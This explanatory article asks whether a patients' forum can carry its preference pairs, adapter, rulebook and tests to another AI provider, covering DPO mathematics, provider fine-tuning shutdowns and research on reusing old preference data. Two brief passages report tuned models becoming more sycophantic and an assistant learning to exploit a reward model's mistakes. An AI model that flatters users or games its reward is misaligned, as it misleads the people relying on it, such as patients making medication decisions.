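# Can a community take its learned preferences and safety tuning to another AI provider?

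## What a community's tuning consists of and who holds it

Tuning an AI language model means adjusting a model that someone else has already trained so that its answers suit a particular use. Companies tune models, and so do communities, which are groups with shared norms, such as a forum, a patients' association, a language community or a cooperative. The trained model that a community adapts for its members is called the base model. Communities often use a base model through a provider, a company or other body that hosts the model and sells or gives access to it.

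A community may later want to leave its provider because prices rise or the provider retires the model. It can take part of its tuning with it. Records and written rules are the easiest to move, since they are text that any system can read. Weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, are the hardest to move because they often sit on the provider's machines and fit only one base model. Training another model on the same records can also produce different values.

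*CommunityBench* (2026) tested 17 models on 12,149 items covering 6,919 communities and found that they had only a limited ability to model what particular communities prefer, which gives communities a reason to tune. Researchers have started to train small add-ons on real communities' posts. *RedditPersona* (Ghaffari, Hosio and colleagues, 2026) collects Reddit posts and comments, sorts the active users into groups in five different ways, and trains one add-on for each way of sorting. The five include sorting by subreddit, by topic and by who interacts with whom, so there is more than one reasonable way to decide who belongs to a community.

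### A patients' forum, from comparisons to tests

In this invented example, a forum for people with a chronic illness wants an assistant that is frank about side effects, never recommends a dose and is gentle with the newly diagnosed. Over two years the forum has built up 12,000 preference pairs, 30,000 moderation decisions, a ten-page rulebook, 600 test questions and one adapter on a hosted model.

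The work starts with members comparing answers. For example, a member asks whether to stop a tablet that causes nausea, and the hosted model writes two answers. Answer A explains what the nausea may mean and urges a call to the clinic before any change. Answer B says only "consult your doctor". The member picks A. The question, both answers and the choice together make one preference pair, and a collection of such pairs is preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the method relies on people finding it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A pair records only which answer the member preferred, and both may be poor.

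One way to use the pairs is to train a reward model, which is a language model altered so that it puts out a single number, a score for an answer, instead of text. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the probability that a member prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

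where e is about 2.718. Say A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1, and the probability comes to 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, because only the difference enters the formula, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices that members really made. A further round of training then has the assistant write answers, scores them with the reward model and shifts the assistant towards the higher-scoring ones, with a penalty for straying too far from where it began.

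The formula can't distinguish a forum where every member leans mildly towards A from one where 73 members in 100 always want A and the other 27 never do, because both produce a one-point lead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares such a reward to a hidden social welfare function, a rule for adding up people's wishes that nobody openly chose. A community that exports only the trained result therefore can't tell from it whether it has such a minority, but it could check if it had also kept the pairs and a record of who made each choice.

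The other way to use the pairs is to train the assistant on them directly, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can optimize the same objective. The method, known as DPO, raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the model the assistant started as. In the paper's experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the longer procedure. It also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so it has the same problem with divided groups. The invented forum used DPO, so it has no reward model to move.

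DPO changes weights, and changing all the weights of a large model is expensive. The forum therefore trained an adapter, a small set of added weights that alters the base model's behaviour while the base model stays fixed. The usual kind is low-rank adaptation. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced it, reports 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. An adapter is thus small and easy to copy, but it consists of corrections to one particular model and does nothing on its own.

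The forum's adapter is stored on the provider's servers. The forum can send it questions but doesn't have a copy of its file, so the provider decides how long the adapter can be trained and used. For example, OpenAI notified its developers on 7 May 2026 of changes to its self-serve fine-tuning. According to the email, quoted in the thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* on OpenAI's developer forum, existing active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, and a tuned model keeps running until OpenAI retires its base model.

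A guard model is a separate model that filters what goes into or comes out of the tuned model by checking it against a safety policy. Many guard models check only for a fixed list of harms, which would serve the forum badly because some members come partly to talk about overdoses and suicidal thoughts. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) introduced guard models that instead apply a policy written by the user. Some older designs can also apply a custom policy. Llama-Guard-4-12B uses its built-in policy by default, but *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) overrode that policy with the written rules of Bluesky, a social network. The forum does the same with its rulebook.

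Nobody made the 30,000 moderation decisions to train an assistant, but they show a good deal about what the forum tolerates. Each one logs a reported post, what a moderator decided, the reason and any appeal. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) go further and treat everything a community accepts, engages with and lets stand as a preference signal, which they use to train models without any labelled pairs. This is attractive for groups too small to collect comparisons, but it risks treating a post that no moderator ever saw as one that members approve of.

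The last part of the forum's tuning is its evaluation suite, a fixed set of 600 test questions with rules for scoring the answers. One question is whether to double a dose after missing one, and an answer that names a dose fails. The forum runs the suite after every change.

### The same comparisons on another base model

Suppose the forum moves its pairs to another provider and trains again. The mathematics of DPO already gives a reason to expect a different assistant. In the solution that Rafailov and colleagues start from, the probability of an answer after training is proportional to

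(probability under the starting model) × e^(r/β)

where r is the reward and β sets how tightly training holds the model to its starting point. Take a question with only two possible answers, let A score one point more than B, and set β to 1. A starting model that gives A and B equal odds ends up choosing A 73% of the time. A starting model that chose A only 10% of the time ends at 23%. With β at 0.25 the figures are 98% and 86%, so the community can shrink the gap by training harder, at the price of pulling the model further from the state in which its developer tested it.

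Reward models also depend on the base model they start from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) follows up an earlier finding about two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, one based on Meta's Llama and the other on Google's Gemma. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Llama version gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variants of "Love". The pattern held across ten leading reward models, with those built on Llama favouring words about individual achievement and those built on Gemma favouring words about relationships.

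Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models, using identical data and settings on both bases. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. More data helped, but removing the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs. Models based on Qwen, from Alibaba, still differed from both with that much data. The smallest run used 13,000 pairs, slightly more than the forum has.

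How far this applies to the forum is uncertain. The test scored mostly single words, the trained models were small (2 to 3 billion parameters), and the pairs were general. Twelve thousand comparisons about one illness may well change a model's answers on that illness more than 12,000 assorted comparisons would. The new base model's existing tendency would probably remain on matters the forum's pairs hardly touch, such as how much to stress independence over relying on family.

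Two studies of the assistants themselves, rather than of reward models, support the same conclusion. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that three preference-training methods, including DPO, barely changed the stances a model had learned in earlier fine-tuning on topics such as abortion. But it used two popular general datasets, and data that covered those topics more might have changed the stances more.

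Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, removed that doubt by controlling the mixture. They took US survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans disagree, and trained eleven versions of one Llama model on mixtures ranging from all-Republican to all-Democratic answers. Then they tried to bring each version back to neutral. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, succeeded for all eleven with a nearly even mixture. DPO on an even mixture left each version near its old leaning, and the extreme versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach neutral. These were multiple-choice opinions with two camps, which are very different from advice about nausea. Still, the result suggests that a forum moving to a model with strong existing leanings should bring written example answers as well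 as comparisons.

Liu and colleagues also found that, on the questions the training covered, the models' answers favored the majority more than the mixture did, though the gap was smaller when the models reasoned before answering. A forum split 70 to 30 could get an assistant that nearly always sides with the majority.

The benefit of old preference pairs also varies by model. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), the same set of pairs raised the win rate on a standard chat benchmark by 12.7 points for one model, 3.1 for another and 0.2 for a third. A community that trained a reward model should not count on reusing it. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models and found that results dropped sharply when the reward model and the assistant came from different lineages, even if the reward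 model scored well on benchmarks. They advise reusing the training recipe rather than the trained reward model, which for a community means keeping the data and the training settings.

### Four questions inside "portable"

Whether the forum's tuning is "portable" depends on which of four things the word means.

Contracts, law and the provider's software determine whether the forum may export the asset. This can be complicated even for the preference pairs, because the provider's model wrote the answers in them and the provider's terms may restrict training another model on its output.

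Another system can easily use a rulebook or a file of pairs. It generally can't use an adapter, because the added weights match the layers of one base model. This would be true even if the forum had tuned an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run subject to its licence, and so had the adapter file on its own disk.

Another provider's model can read a community's rulebook, but it may not act on it as the tuned model did. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used 75,000 comments to test whether models could recognise those that 15 Reddit communities valued. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best result from prompting alone was 0.62. Small language models with adapters scored 0.64 to 0.71, and text classifiers trained on the communities' data reached 0.74. The lowest adapter score is hardly better than prompting, and recognising a valued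 comment is a different task from writing one. Still, the results suggest that ten pages of rules in a prompt can't replace the adapter.

Even when an asset is fully exportable, the forum may still need money or time to restore its effect on a new model. If the saved pairs work on the new model, the forum pays for a training run and a round of testing. If they do not, members must compare answers again, which takes 400 hours for 12,000 pairs at two minutes each.

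According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a customer using a closed hosted model controls the prompt, the context and the guardrails around each call, but not the weights, the model's updates or whatever the provider logs. A community can also lose control of its records if it keeps them only in the provider's tools. For example, OpenAI made stored tests on its Evals platform read-only on 31 October 2026 and scheduled the platform's shutdown for 30 November, according to its *Deprecations* page. The table assumes that the invented forum kept its own copies of its records.

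| Asset | Where the forum's version is | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 preference pairs | Forum's database, with a copy at the provider for training | Forum, within the provider's terms on model-written answers |
| Adapter | Provider's servers | Provider; the forum can only send it questions |
| Base model under the adapter | Provider's servers | Provider, including updates and retirement |
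| Ten-page rulebook | Forum's documents, with a copy in the prompt | Forum |
| Guard model set up with the rulebook | Forum's own server | Forum, within the guard model's licence |
| Provider's built-in filters | Provider's servers | Provider |
| 30,000 moderation decisions | Forum's database | Forum, subject to the privacy of the members concerned |
| 600 test questions and scoring rules | Forum's files | Forum |
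| Past test results and usage logs | Provider's dashboard | Provider, except for what the forum has downloaded |

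## What AI providers let a customer take away

The forum in the example can copy everything it wrote or recorded itself. Its adapter is harder to copy because the provider holds the only copy. Whether a real community could get such a file depends mainly on which host it used for training. Some hosts provide the weights of a tuned model on request. Others keep them, so the community can use its model only as long as the host is willing to run it.

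### Tuning a closed model

A closed model is one whose developer does not release the weights, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. To tune one, a customer uploads a file of examples and starts a training job, which returns the name of the tuned model. OpenAI documents this in *Create fine-tuning job*, a page of its technical reference. The customer puts that name in its requests, and OpenAI runs the model. In the forum thread *Download Fine-Tuned Model to Local PC*, a developer asked how to get the model itself, and another user answered that customers can download their training file but not the model.

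Downloading the adapter would be of little use anyway, because the customer has no copy of GPT-4o to attach it to. Customers have no copies of Gemini or Claude either. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reported in May that Google still offered managed tuning of Gemini through Vertex AI, its cloud service, and that business customers could tune Claude through Amazon's Bedrock. A community that tuned Claude this way would depend on both Amazon, which runs the service, and Anthropic, which decides when to retire a model.

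A community can also lose access to text that it writes directly into a provider's tools. OpenAI let developers store prompts on its platform as reusable objects, but it scheduled that feature to close on 30 November 2026, the same day as its Evals platform, and told developers to move the text into their own code. Copying a ten-page rulebook takes a minute, but someone has to remember to do it before the feature closes.

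### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organizations that had never run one. On 2 July it stopped accepting them from organizations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, so a community that had tuned a model but left it unused over the spring could no longer retrain it. The remaining customers could originally start new jobs until 6 January 2027, but OpenAI has since moved that deadline up to 15 December 2026, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), a checklist for people who run websites.

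The retirement of base models matters more than the end of training, because a tuned model stops working when its base model is retired. In April 2026 OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and two older models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, on 23 October. The notice also covered o4-mini, a reasoning model that customers could tune. Four days after the shutdown date, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had taken older versions of GPT-4 and o1 out of service on schedule. Batista wrote only about the base models, but under OpenAI's rule the tuned versions should have stopped with them.

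On 14 October OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. These seem to be the last models that OpenAI had opened to self-serve tuning, so its standard service will probably run no such tuned models after that date. A community that starts a tuning job on the last permitted day would have about a month to use the result. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a retired model by arranging dedicated capacity through its sales team, but a patients' forum is unlikely to have the budget for this.

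OpenAI also gave short notice. Its policy promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns call for less. These four models got three months, and OpenAI gave no reason, as Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out. In May, in the thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer had asked whether the money spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini was wasted. Another developer replied that there would be six months' warning, which was a fair reading of the policy, but the notice turned out to be three months.

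OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models. It costs less per token (the unit of text that providers bill for), but it reasons before answering by default, which can slow answers and offset some of the saving. It has none of the community's tuning, so the community would have to put its norms into a prompt.

OpenAI thinks prompting is usually good enough. In an email that Sawers quotes, the company told developers that newer models follow instructions much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it was seeing fewer uses that need fine-tuning. This is plausible for a business that wants its invoices in a fixed format. It is less clear for a community's norms, since adapters beat prompts in the Reddit test by Goyal and colleagues, though sometimes narrowly.

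Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI, who sees developers splitting into two groups. A few companies with their own machine-learning teams train models more than ever, while everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Arize and Tessl, the company that published Sawers's article, both sell products for the second kind of work, so they have an interest in this account. Most communities would be in the second group because they can't pay for a training team.

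### The same models at Microsoft

Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models, with a slower retirement timetable. In 2025 it announced longer support for tuned versions of GPT-4o, saying that not every customer had time to retrain and evaluate before the model retired. In February 2026 a Microsoft employee added in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) that existing customers could keep training new versions until at least the end of September 2026 and run them until 31 March 2027. By June Microsoft had pushed both dates back again. Training on GPT-4o now ends no earlier than 1 April 2027, and tuned models run until 1 October 2027. For the GPT-4.1 family the dates are 14 April and 14 October.

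A tuned GPT-4o will therefore last eight and a half months longer at Microsoft than at OpenAI. Both companies host the same base model, so each one's retirement date is a business decision, and the model's age can't be what forces a community to leave in January.

This does not mean that a community can move its tuned model to another provider. Microsoft's February post invited OpenAI's customers to bring their training data and tune again with their existing code. This is about the easiest move available, since the examples and base model stay the same, but the forum would still have to pay for a training run and go through its 600 test questions afterwards. It may also be too late to move, because the post gave newcomers until 31 March 2026 to become tuning customers for GPT-4o. A community that had used only OpenAI and learned of the closure in May had already missed that date.

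### Open-weight models, hosted or at home

A community that tunes an open-weight model can often take the tuned model with it. Together AI, which hosts such models, lets customers download the tuned weights with a one-line command and use them outside its platform. The command downloads the latest version by default, but customers can choose a checkpoint saved earlier in training, which is useful if later training made the assistant worse. Nscale, another host, documents a similar request in *Download model* that returns the weights and the model's settings.

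Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises tuning of Qwen, GLM and Kimi, three Chinese model families, into "custom models you own". "Own" slightly overstates the customer's rights, since the base model's licence still applies. If the download holds only an adapter, the community should also save the exact version of the base model, because the adapter contains only changes to that model, which may later be unavailable.

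A community that tunes an open-weight model on a hosted service can download the result only if the host allows it. In August 2024 a developer asked on Microsoft's question site how to export a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 tuned in Azure AI Studio. Vinodh247 (2024) replied in the accepted answer to *Locally Downloading Azure AI Studio Fine tuned Models* that Azure did not support this, although anyone could download the untuned Llama. Microsoft may have changed this since. A community should check whether a host allows downloads before it trains, while it can still choose another host without losing any work.

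Some hosts also let customers control more of the training method. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a training service, Tinker, for which the customer supplies both the data and the code that sets the training objective and rewards. The customer then has the complete training recipe on its own computer and can reuse it on another model, as Malik and colleagues advise.

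The last option is for the community to run everything itself. Anyone can download OpenAI's open-weight models, called gpt-oss, for free and run them on their own machines, and by default OpenAI receives none of the data. A forum that tuned gpt-oss on its own server would have the base model, the adapter and the logs, and no company could retire them. It would also need someone to keep the server running and secure, and it would have to rely on its own guard model without a provider's filters as backup.

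In every row of the table, the customer can keep the training file, since it supplied the file in the first place.

| Service | Tuned weights | Base model | How long the tuned model runs | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | No download | Closed | Until 14 January 2027 | OpenAI, November 2026; *Download Fine-Tuned Model to Local PC*, undated |
| Microsoft, GPT-4o | Customer must train again to move in | Closed | Until 1 October 2027 | Microsoft, June 2026 |
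| Google, Gemini on Vertex AI | Of no use outside Google's service | Closed | As long as Google supports it | Sawers, May 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Of no use without Claude's own weights | Closed | As long as both companies support it | Sawers, May 2026 |
| Together AI, open-weight models | Download by command | Open | As long as the customer keeps the files | Together AI, November 2024 |
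| Nscale, open-weight models | Download with settings | Open | As long as the customer keeps the files | Nscale, June 2025 |
| Self-hosted gpt-oss | Already on the customer's disk | Open | As long as the customer keeps the files | OpenAI, undated |

### Promises not to train on a model's answers

The forum has saved its preference pairs, but the old provider's terms may still limit how it can use the answers in them.

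OpenAI's 2025 terms for business customers give the customer ownership of the model's output but forbid using it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services. The two exceptions are training a model that mainly sorts or classifies data, provided the customer does not distribute or sell it to others, and fine-tuning models within OpenAI's own service. Anthropic's commercial terms from the same period bar customers from using Claude to build competing products or train competing AI models without Anthropic's express approval. Google's terms for the Gemini API bar using the service to develop models that compete with it. Companies revise these terms often, so a community would need to check the version in force when it moves.

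All three restrictions depend on what counts as competing. Suppose the forum wants to copy its tuned model before the shutdown through distillation, which means sending the model several thousand questions, saving the answers and training a new model to imitate them. Arguably, an assistant that serves people with one illness and isn't sold competes with nobody. But it would replace a service that the forum used to pay for, and it would probably answer general questions as well. The clauses don't make clear which reading is right. A small organization with no lawyer would be wise to ask the provider for written permission or to avoid training on the answers.

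The two exceptions in OpenAI's terms are less useful than they may seem. The first would let the forum use old answers to train a filter that flags messages naming a dose, but the forum couldn't share that filter with a sister forum. The second lets customers reuse output freely while they stay with OpenAI, but it loses most of its value on 15 December, when self-serve tuning ends.

Saving old answers for comparison looks much safer than training on them. OpenAI itself advises developers to run typical requests on both the old and new models and compare the outputs before switching. The forum could keep its old model's answers to the 600 test questions for this purpose, but it would have to collect them while the model still runs.

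These clauses don't cover what the members wrote themselves, including their questions, their reasons for preferring an answer, the rulebook and any example answers written by volunteers. But a record that a member preferred answer A is of little use without the text of A. A community that is still collecting comparisons could have an open-weight model write the answers instead, though licences for these models differ as well. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade using its output to improve other language models. From Llama 3.1 onwards Meta allows it, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no clause of this kind.

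### What individuals can move between chatbots

Switching providers has recently become easier for people who use a chatbot on their own account. They may have two things to move, the transcripts of their past conversations (chat history) and the profile the chatbot has built of them (memory).

*How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that most major chatbots let users download their conversations. ChatGPT and Claude both do. Companies differ in what they accept from a rival. Google's November notice, *ICYMI* (2026), invites users to bring AI-written summaries and ZIP files of chats into Gemini. Meta accepts chat files. Anthropic has users bring a memory summary, and *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* (Shanklin, 2026) describes the move as simple for those who know where to look. A summary leaves out most of what the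 transcripts contain, so "without losing any information" is too strong for a move that relies on one.

These imports make it hard to choose what to bring. Someone who moves a chat file brings everything in it, from a job search to a health scare, and all of it comes under the new company's terms, including its rules on using chats for training. In 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights non-profit, built a tool called Selective Memory to help users choose. It reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file on the user's own computer and flags conversations that may be sensitive, using simple keyword and pattern rules for subjects such as health, money and location. The user decides which conversations to keep and what to black out, and the tool writes a clean file for the new service. The Center calls it a demonstration meant to prompt action from AI companies.

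The tool is still awkward to use because users have to install Python, a programming language, and go through conversations one by one. Tech and Social Cohesion also warns that the tool's categories won't fit everywhere, since in a conflict zone a person's religion or attendance at a protest may be the dangerous detail. Nearly all conversations by members of the patients' forum are about health, so a health filter would flag almost everything and members would have to sort it by hand.

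These tools move one person's account, which is the larger problem for a group. If 500 members each took their history to Gemini, Gemini would have 500 separate profiles and no record of what the forum had agreed on. A member's chats might show that she likes blunt answers, but not that the forum voted never to recommend a dose, or that a third of the members voted against. Importing a chat file also gives the new chatbot text to read without changing its weights, so the behaviour that the forum trained into its adapter does not transfer. The organizers would need every member's consent to pool the files, because each one holds a patient's private questions, often about relatives as well.

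## Using old preference data to train a new model

The forum's 12,000 preference pairs fit in one file, which any service that offers DPO training can read. But members chose between answers that the old model wrote, and a new model may write so differently that it would rarely produce either one. Preference data is on-policy if the model being trained wrote the answers, and off-policy otherwise. When a community changes its base model, all its saved pairs become off-policy.

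### Why unlikely answers teach little

For each pair, DPO adjusts the model's weights to reduce a loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(A) / p₀(A)) − log(p(B) / p₀(B))])

A is the answer the member chose, and B is the one she rejected. The probability of an answer is p under the model being trained and p₀ under the same model before training. As before, β sets how tightly training holds the model to its starting point, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the Bradley-Terry formula. At the start of training, p equals p₀, so the loss is 0.69 for every pair, no matter how likely its answers are.

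The loss contains only ratios, so it can fall a long way without changing what the model writes. Suppose A is 200 tokens long and the new model gives each token a 5% chance, when it might give 60% to the tokens of an answer in its own style. Training raises the 5% to 6.1% and leaves B unchanged. Over 200 tokens, this makes A about 10^17 times more likely. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the loss drops to 0.02, close to its minimum of zero. But at 6.1% per token, the model will still almost never write A.

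By then the model is learning almost nothing more from the pair. The pair's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 − σ(z), where z is everything inside the outer brackets, and that factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.02. *P²-DPO* (2026), a paper on models that read images, describes the extreme case, where the starting model would never write the preferred answer. The pair then has no effect, and DPO can't teach that answer.

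*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that the gap between A and B can widen while both become less likely, which also lowers the loss. If the chance of A halves and the chance of B falls to a hundredth of what it was, the loss still falls from 0.69 to 0.52. The model then more often gives other answers that no member has compared, and in the forum's case, one of them might name a dose.

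Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove a related result, that DPO cannot promote a good answer that appears in none of the pairs. The proof seems to treat each answer's probability as separate from the others. In a real network all answers depend on the same weights, so training on pairs written by the old model can still change how the new model writes, though experiments would be needed to measure how much.

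### Old pairs and fresh pairs in experiments

Sun and colleagues trained different models on the same set of old preference pairs, from the public dataset UltraFeedback, and found that the pairs helped some models far more than others. They also trained each model on pairs of its own answers. The table shows each model's win rate, in percent, on a chat benchmark that corrects for answer length.

| Model | Before training | After old pairs | After pairs of its own answers |
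|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8 billion parameters) | 24.59 | 27.73 (+3.14) | 34.04 (+9.45) |
| Zephyr (7 billion) | 8.12 | 20.77 (+12.65) | 13.70 (+5.58) |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 5.81 | 5.97 (+0.16) | 4.21 (−1.60) |

Sun and colleagues explain the reversal by dividing training into two stages. A model with little preference training gains most from varied answers, even if other models wrote them, but later it gains more from good answers close to its own. Consistent with this account, after one round of training on old pairs, Zephyr gained another 12.51 points from a second round on its own answers but only 3.00 from a second round on more old pairs. The models a community would move to today have already had a lot of preference training, so they probably resemble Llama-3 more than Zephyr.

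A reward model called PairRM labelled both sets of pairs instead of human judges, so the experiment measured how well each set teaches a new model PairRM's preferences. The preferences of a patients' forum are less regular than a program's, and old pairs might teach them better or worse.

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) ran a similar test in seven European languages. Training EuroLLM-9B on its own answers improved its benchmark scores in 10 of 14 settings, by up to 3.6 points, though most gains were only about a point. When the answers came from a different model, aya-3B, the best gain was 1.7 points and several scores fell slightly. *CROCO* concludes that the source of the answers matters more than their quality. But aya-3B is a third of EuroLLM's size and may well write worse answers, so the test doesn't really separate the effect of source from the effect of quality.

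In Pan and colleagues' experiments, improving the chosen answers raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers stayed about the same. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. This is a problem for a community with old data, because each chosen answer was the better of two that an older model wrote. If the new model already writes better answers, training on the old pairs may make it worse.

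Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 models on pairs of math solutions written by a Qwen model. On a test of school arithmetic, DPO with the same pairs raised the pretrained model's score from 20.0% to 44.5% but lowered the chat version's score from 82.0% to 77.6%.

A different training method, Kim and colleagues' RePO, avoided much of the damage. DPO in effect assumes that the model being trained wrote the answers, whereas RePO corrects for the model that actually wrote them. A simplified version works when nobody recorded that model's probabilities. On a harder mathematics test, the simplified version raised the chat model's score from 42.2% to 46.5%, while DPO lowered it to 34.6%. On school arithmetic, the simplified version still lowered the score slightly, to 80.4%. These results are promising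 for data from another model family, but they come from problems with one right answer, unlike the question of how best to tell someone about side effects.

Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, studied when old answers fail as training data for a new model. They saved the solutions that Qwen models had written during their own training and used them to train five smaller models. DPO alone left Gemma-2-2B near its untrained score. DPO did badly on the models that assigned the lowest probability to the preferred solutions, as one would expect from the loss formula. A first round of supervised fine-tuning, on solutions to the easiest problems, made such solutions more probable before DPO began. Adding this round raised Gemma's score on a mathematics test from 4.3% to 17.1%. For the three models that already assigned the solutions a reasonable probability, it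 changed scores by three points at most.

A community can therefore check its old preference data before paying for training by measuring the probability the new model assigns to the preferred answers, which is possible with any open-weight model. If most of the answers are likely, DPO on the old pairs is worth trying. If few are, the community could begin with supervised fine-tuning, but only briefly, because Zhang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on outside answers lowered scores in almost every language, by as much as 11.3 points. Another option is weighted preference optimization, a version of DPO that gives more weight to the pairs that best fit the current model.

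The best evidence from real people comes from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the answers of 21 AI models in 2023. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used DPO to train a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, on everyone's ratings together. In 2025 the study invited 530 of the original participants back to try the tuned model without knowing which model was which. Offered one answer from each of four models, they picked the tuned model's 28.5% of the time and the untuned Llama's 22.0%. The old data helped even though all the training answers were two years old and off-policy, meaning that other models had written them.

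Training on the old preference data had some unwelcome effects. The tuned models wrote longer answers, although the 2023 models had been instructed to stay under 50 words, and length accounted for much of the pooled model's advantage. Tuning also made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants rewarded both traits in a short test, but a patient who wants to stop taking a tablet may be worse off with an assistant that tends to agree.

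When participants were shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still described their preferences. This is a good reason for the forum to keep its members' stated reasons even if it has to replace every answer in the file.

### A reward model as the carrier

DPO learns only from the answers in the file. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a separate reward model eases this problem because it can score answers the new model has just written. If the forum trained a reward model on its old pairs and used it to train the new assistant, all the answers in that second step would be on-policy.

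Malik and colleagues found that results were worse when the reward model and the assistant came from different lineages. Their assistant, Tulu 3 8B SFT, initially averaged 54.1 over nine tests. Reward models from its own lineage generally raised that average to around 60, even when their own benchmark scores were mediocre. Reward models built on Meta's chat version of Llama often did not improve it. Results also fell when the reward model had learned from a different collection of prompts.

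The lineages in that test were fairly close, since Tulu and Meta's chat model share the same pretrained Llama 3.1 and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues left out reward models that cut text into different tokens from Tulu's, because combining the two is complicated. A community moving from Llama to Qwen would face that complication and possibly a larger drop.

An old reward model can also be used without further training, to pick the best of several answers. In another experiment, Tulu wrote 16 answers to each question and a reward model chose one. Across 113 reward models, those with higher benchmark scores generally picked better answers, even when they came from the other lineage. The forum could do the same with a closed model that it can't tune, but it would have to pay for several answers to every question.

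An old reward model can also label answers once, before training begins. Zhang and colleagues did this with a reward model built on Qwen and trained only on English preferences. It scored EuroLLM's answers, and DPO on the resulting pairs worked in most languages. When the reward model scored new answers throughout training, EuroLLM's Danish results barely changed. Zhang and colleagues suspect that continuous scoring magnifies a reward model's mistakes because the assistant keeps learning to exploit them. They tried continuous scoring in only one language, but the result agrees with Malik and colleagues' findings and suggests that the forum should use a borrowed or old reward model only to label answers before training.

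### Values that come from the base model

A reward model trained on the forum's pairs would also bring in preferences that no member expressed, such as the leanings towards "Freedom" and "Love" that Christian and colleagues found. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to each of 54 questions. Half the questions asked for something like the greatest thing ever, and half for the worst. Among the top ten answers to the positive questions, Gemma-based models had on average five words about relationships and none about individual achievement. Llama-based models had between three and four about relationships and two or three about achievement.

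On the positive questions, Llama-based models also ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The results for these themes were less clear on the negative questions.

The split existed before preference training. Christian and colleagues found it in the word probabilities of the chat models used to build the reward models, and in the pretrained models used to build those chat models. They compared Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion. In all 21 combinations, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" relative to Gemma. The gap generally grew with size, so a community can't avoid the problem by choosing a bigger model.

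Preference data can narrow the gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based models, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to bring them close together. The training runs used about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from one dataset and 77,000 from a second, and the choice of dataset made little difference. Qwen-based models stayed apart from both and leaned towards relationships even more than Gemma-based models did.

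Two reward models from other developers still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may also have preserved the base model's leanings.

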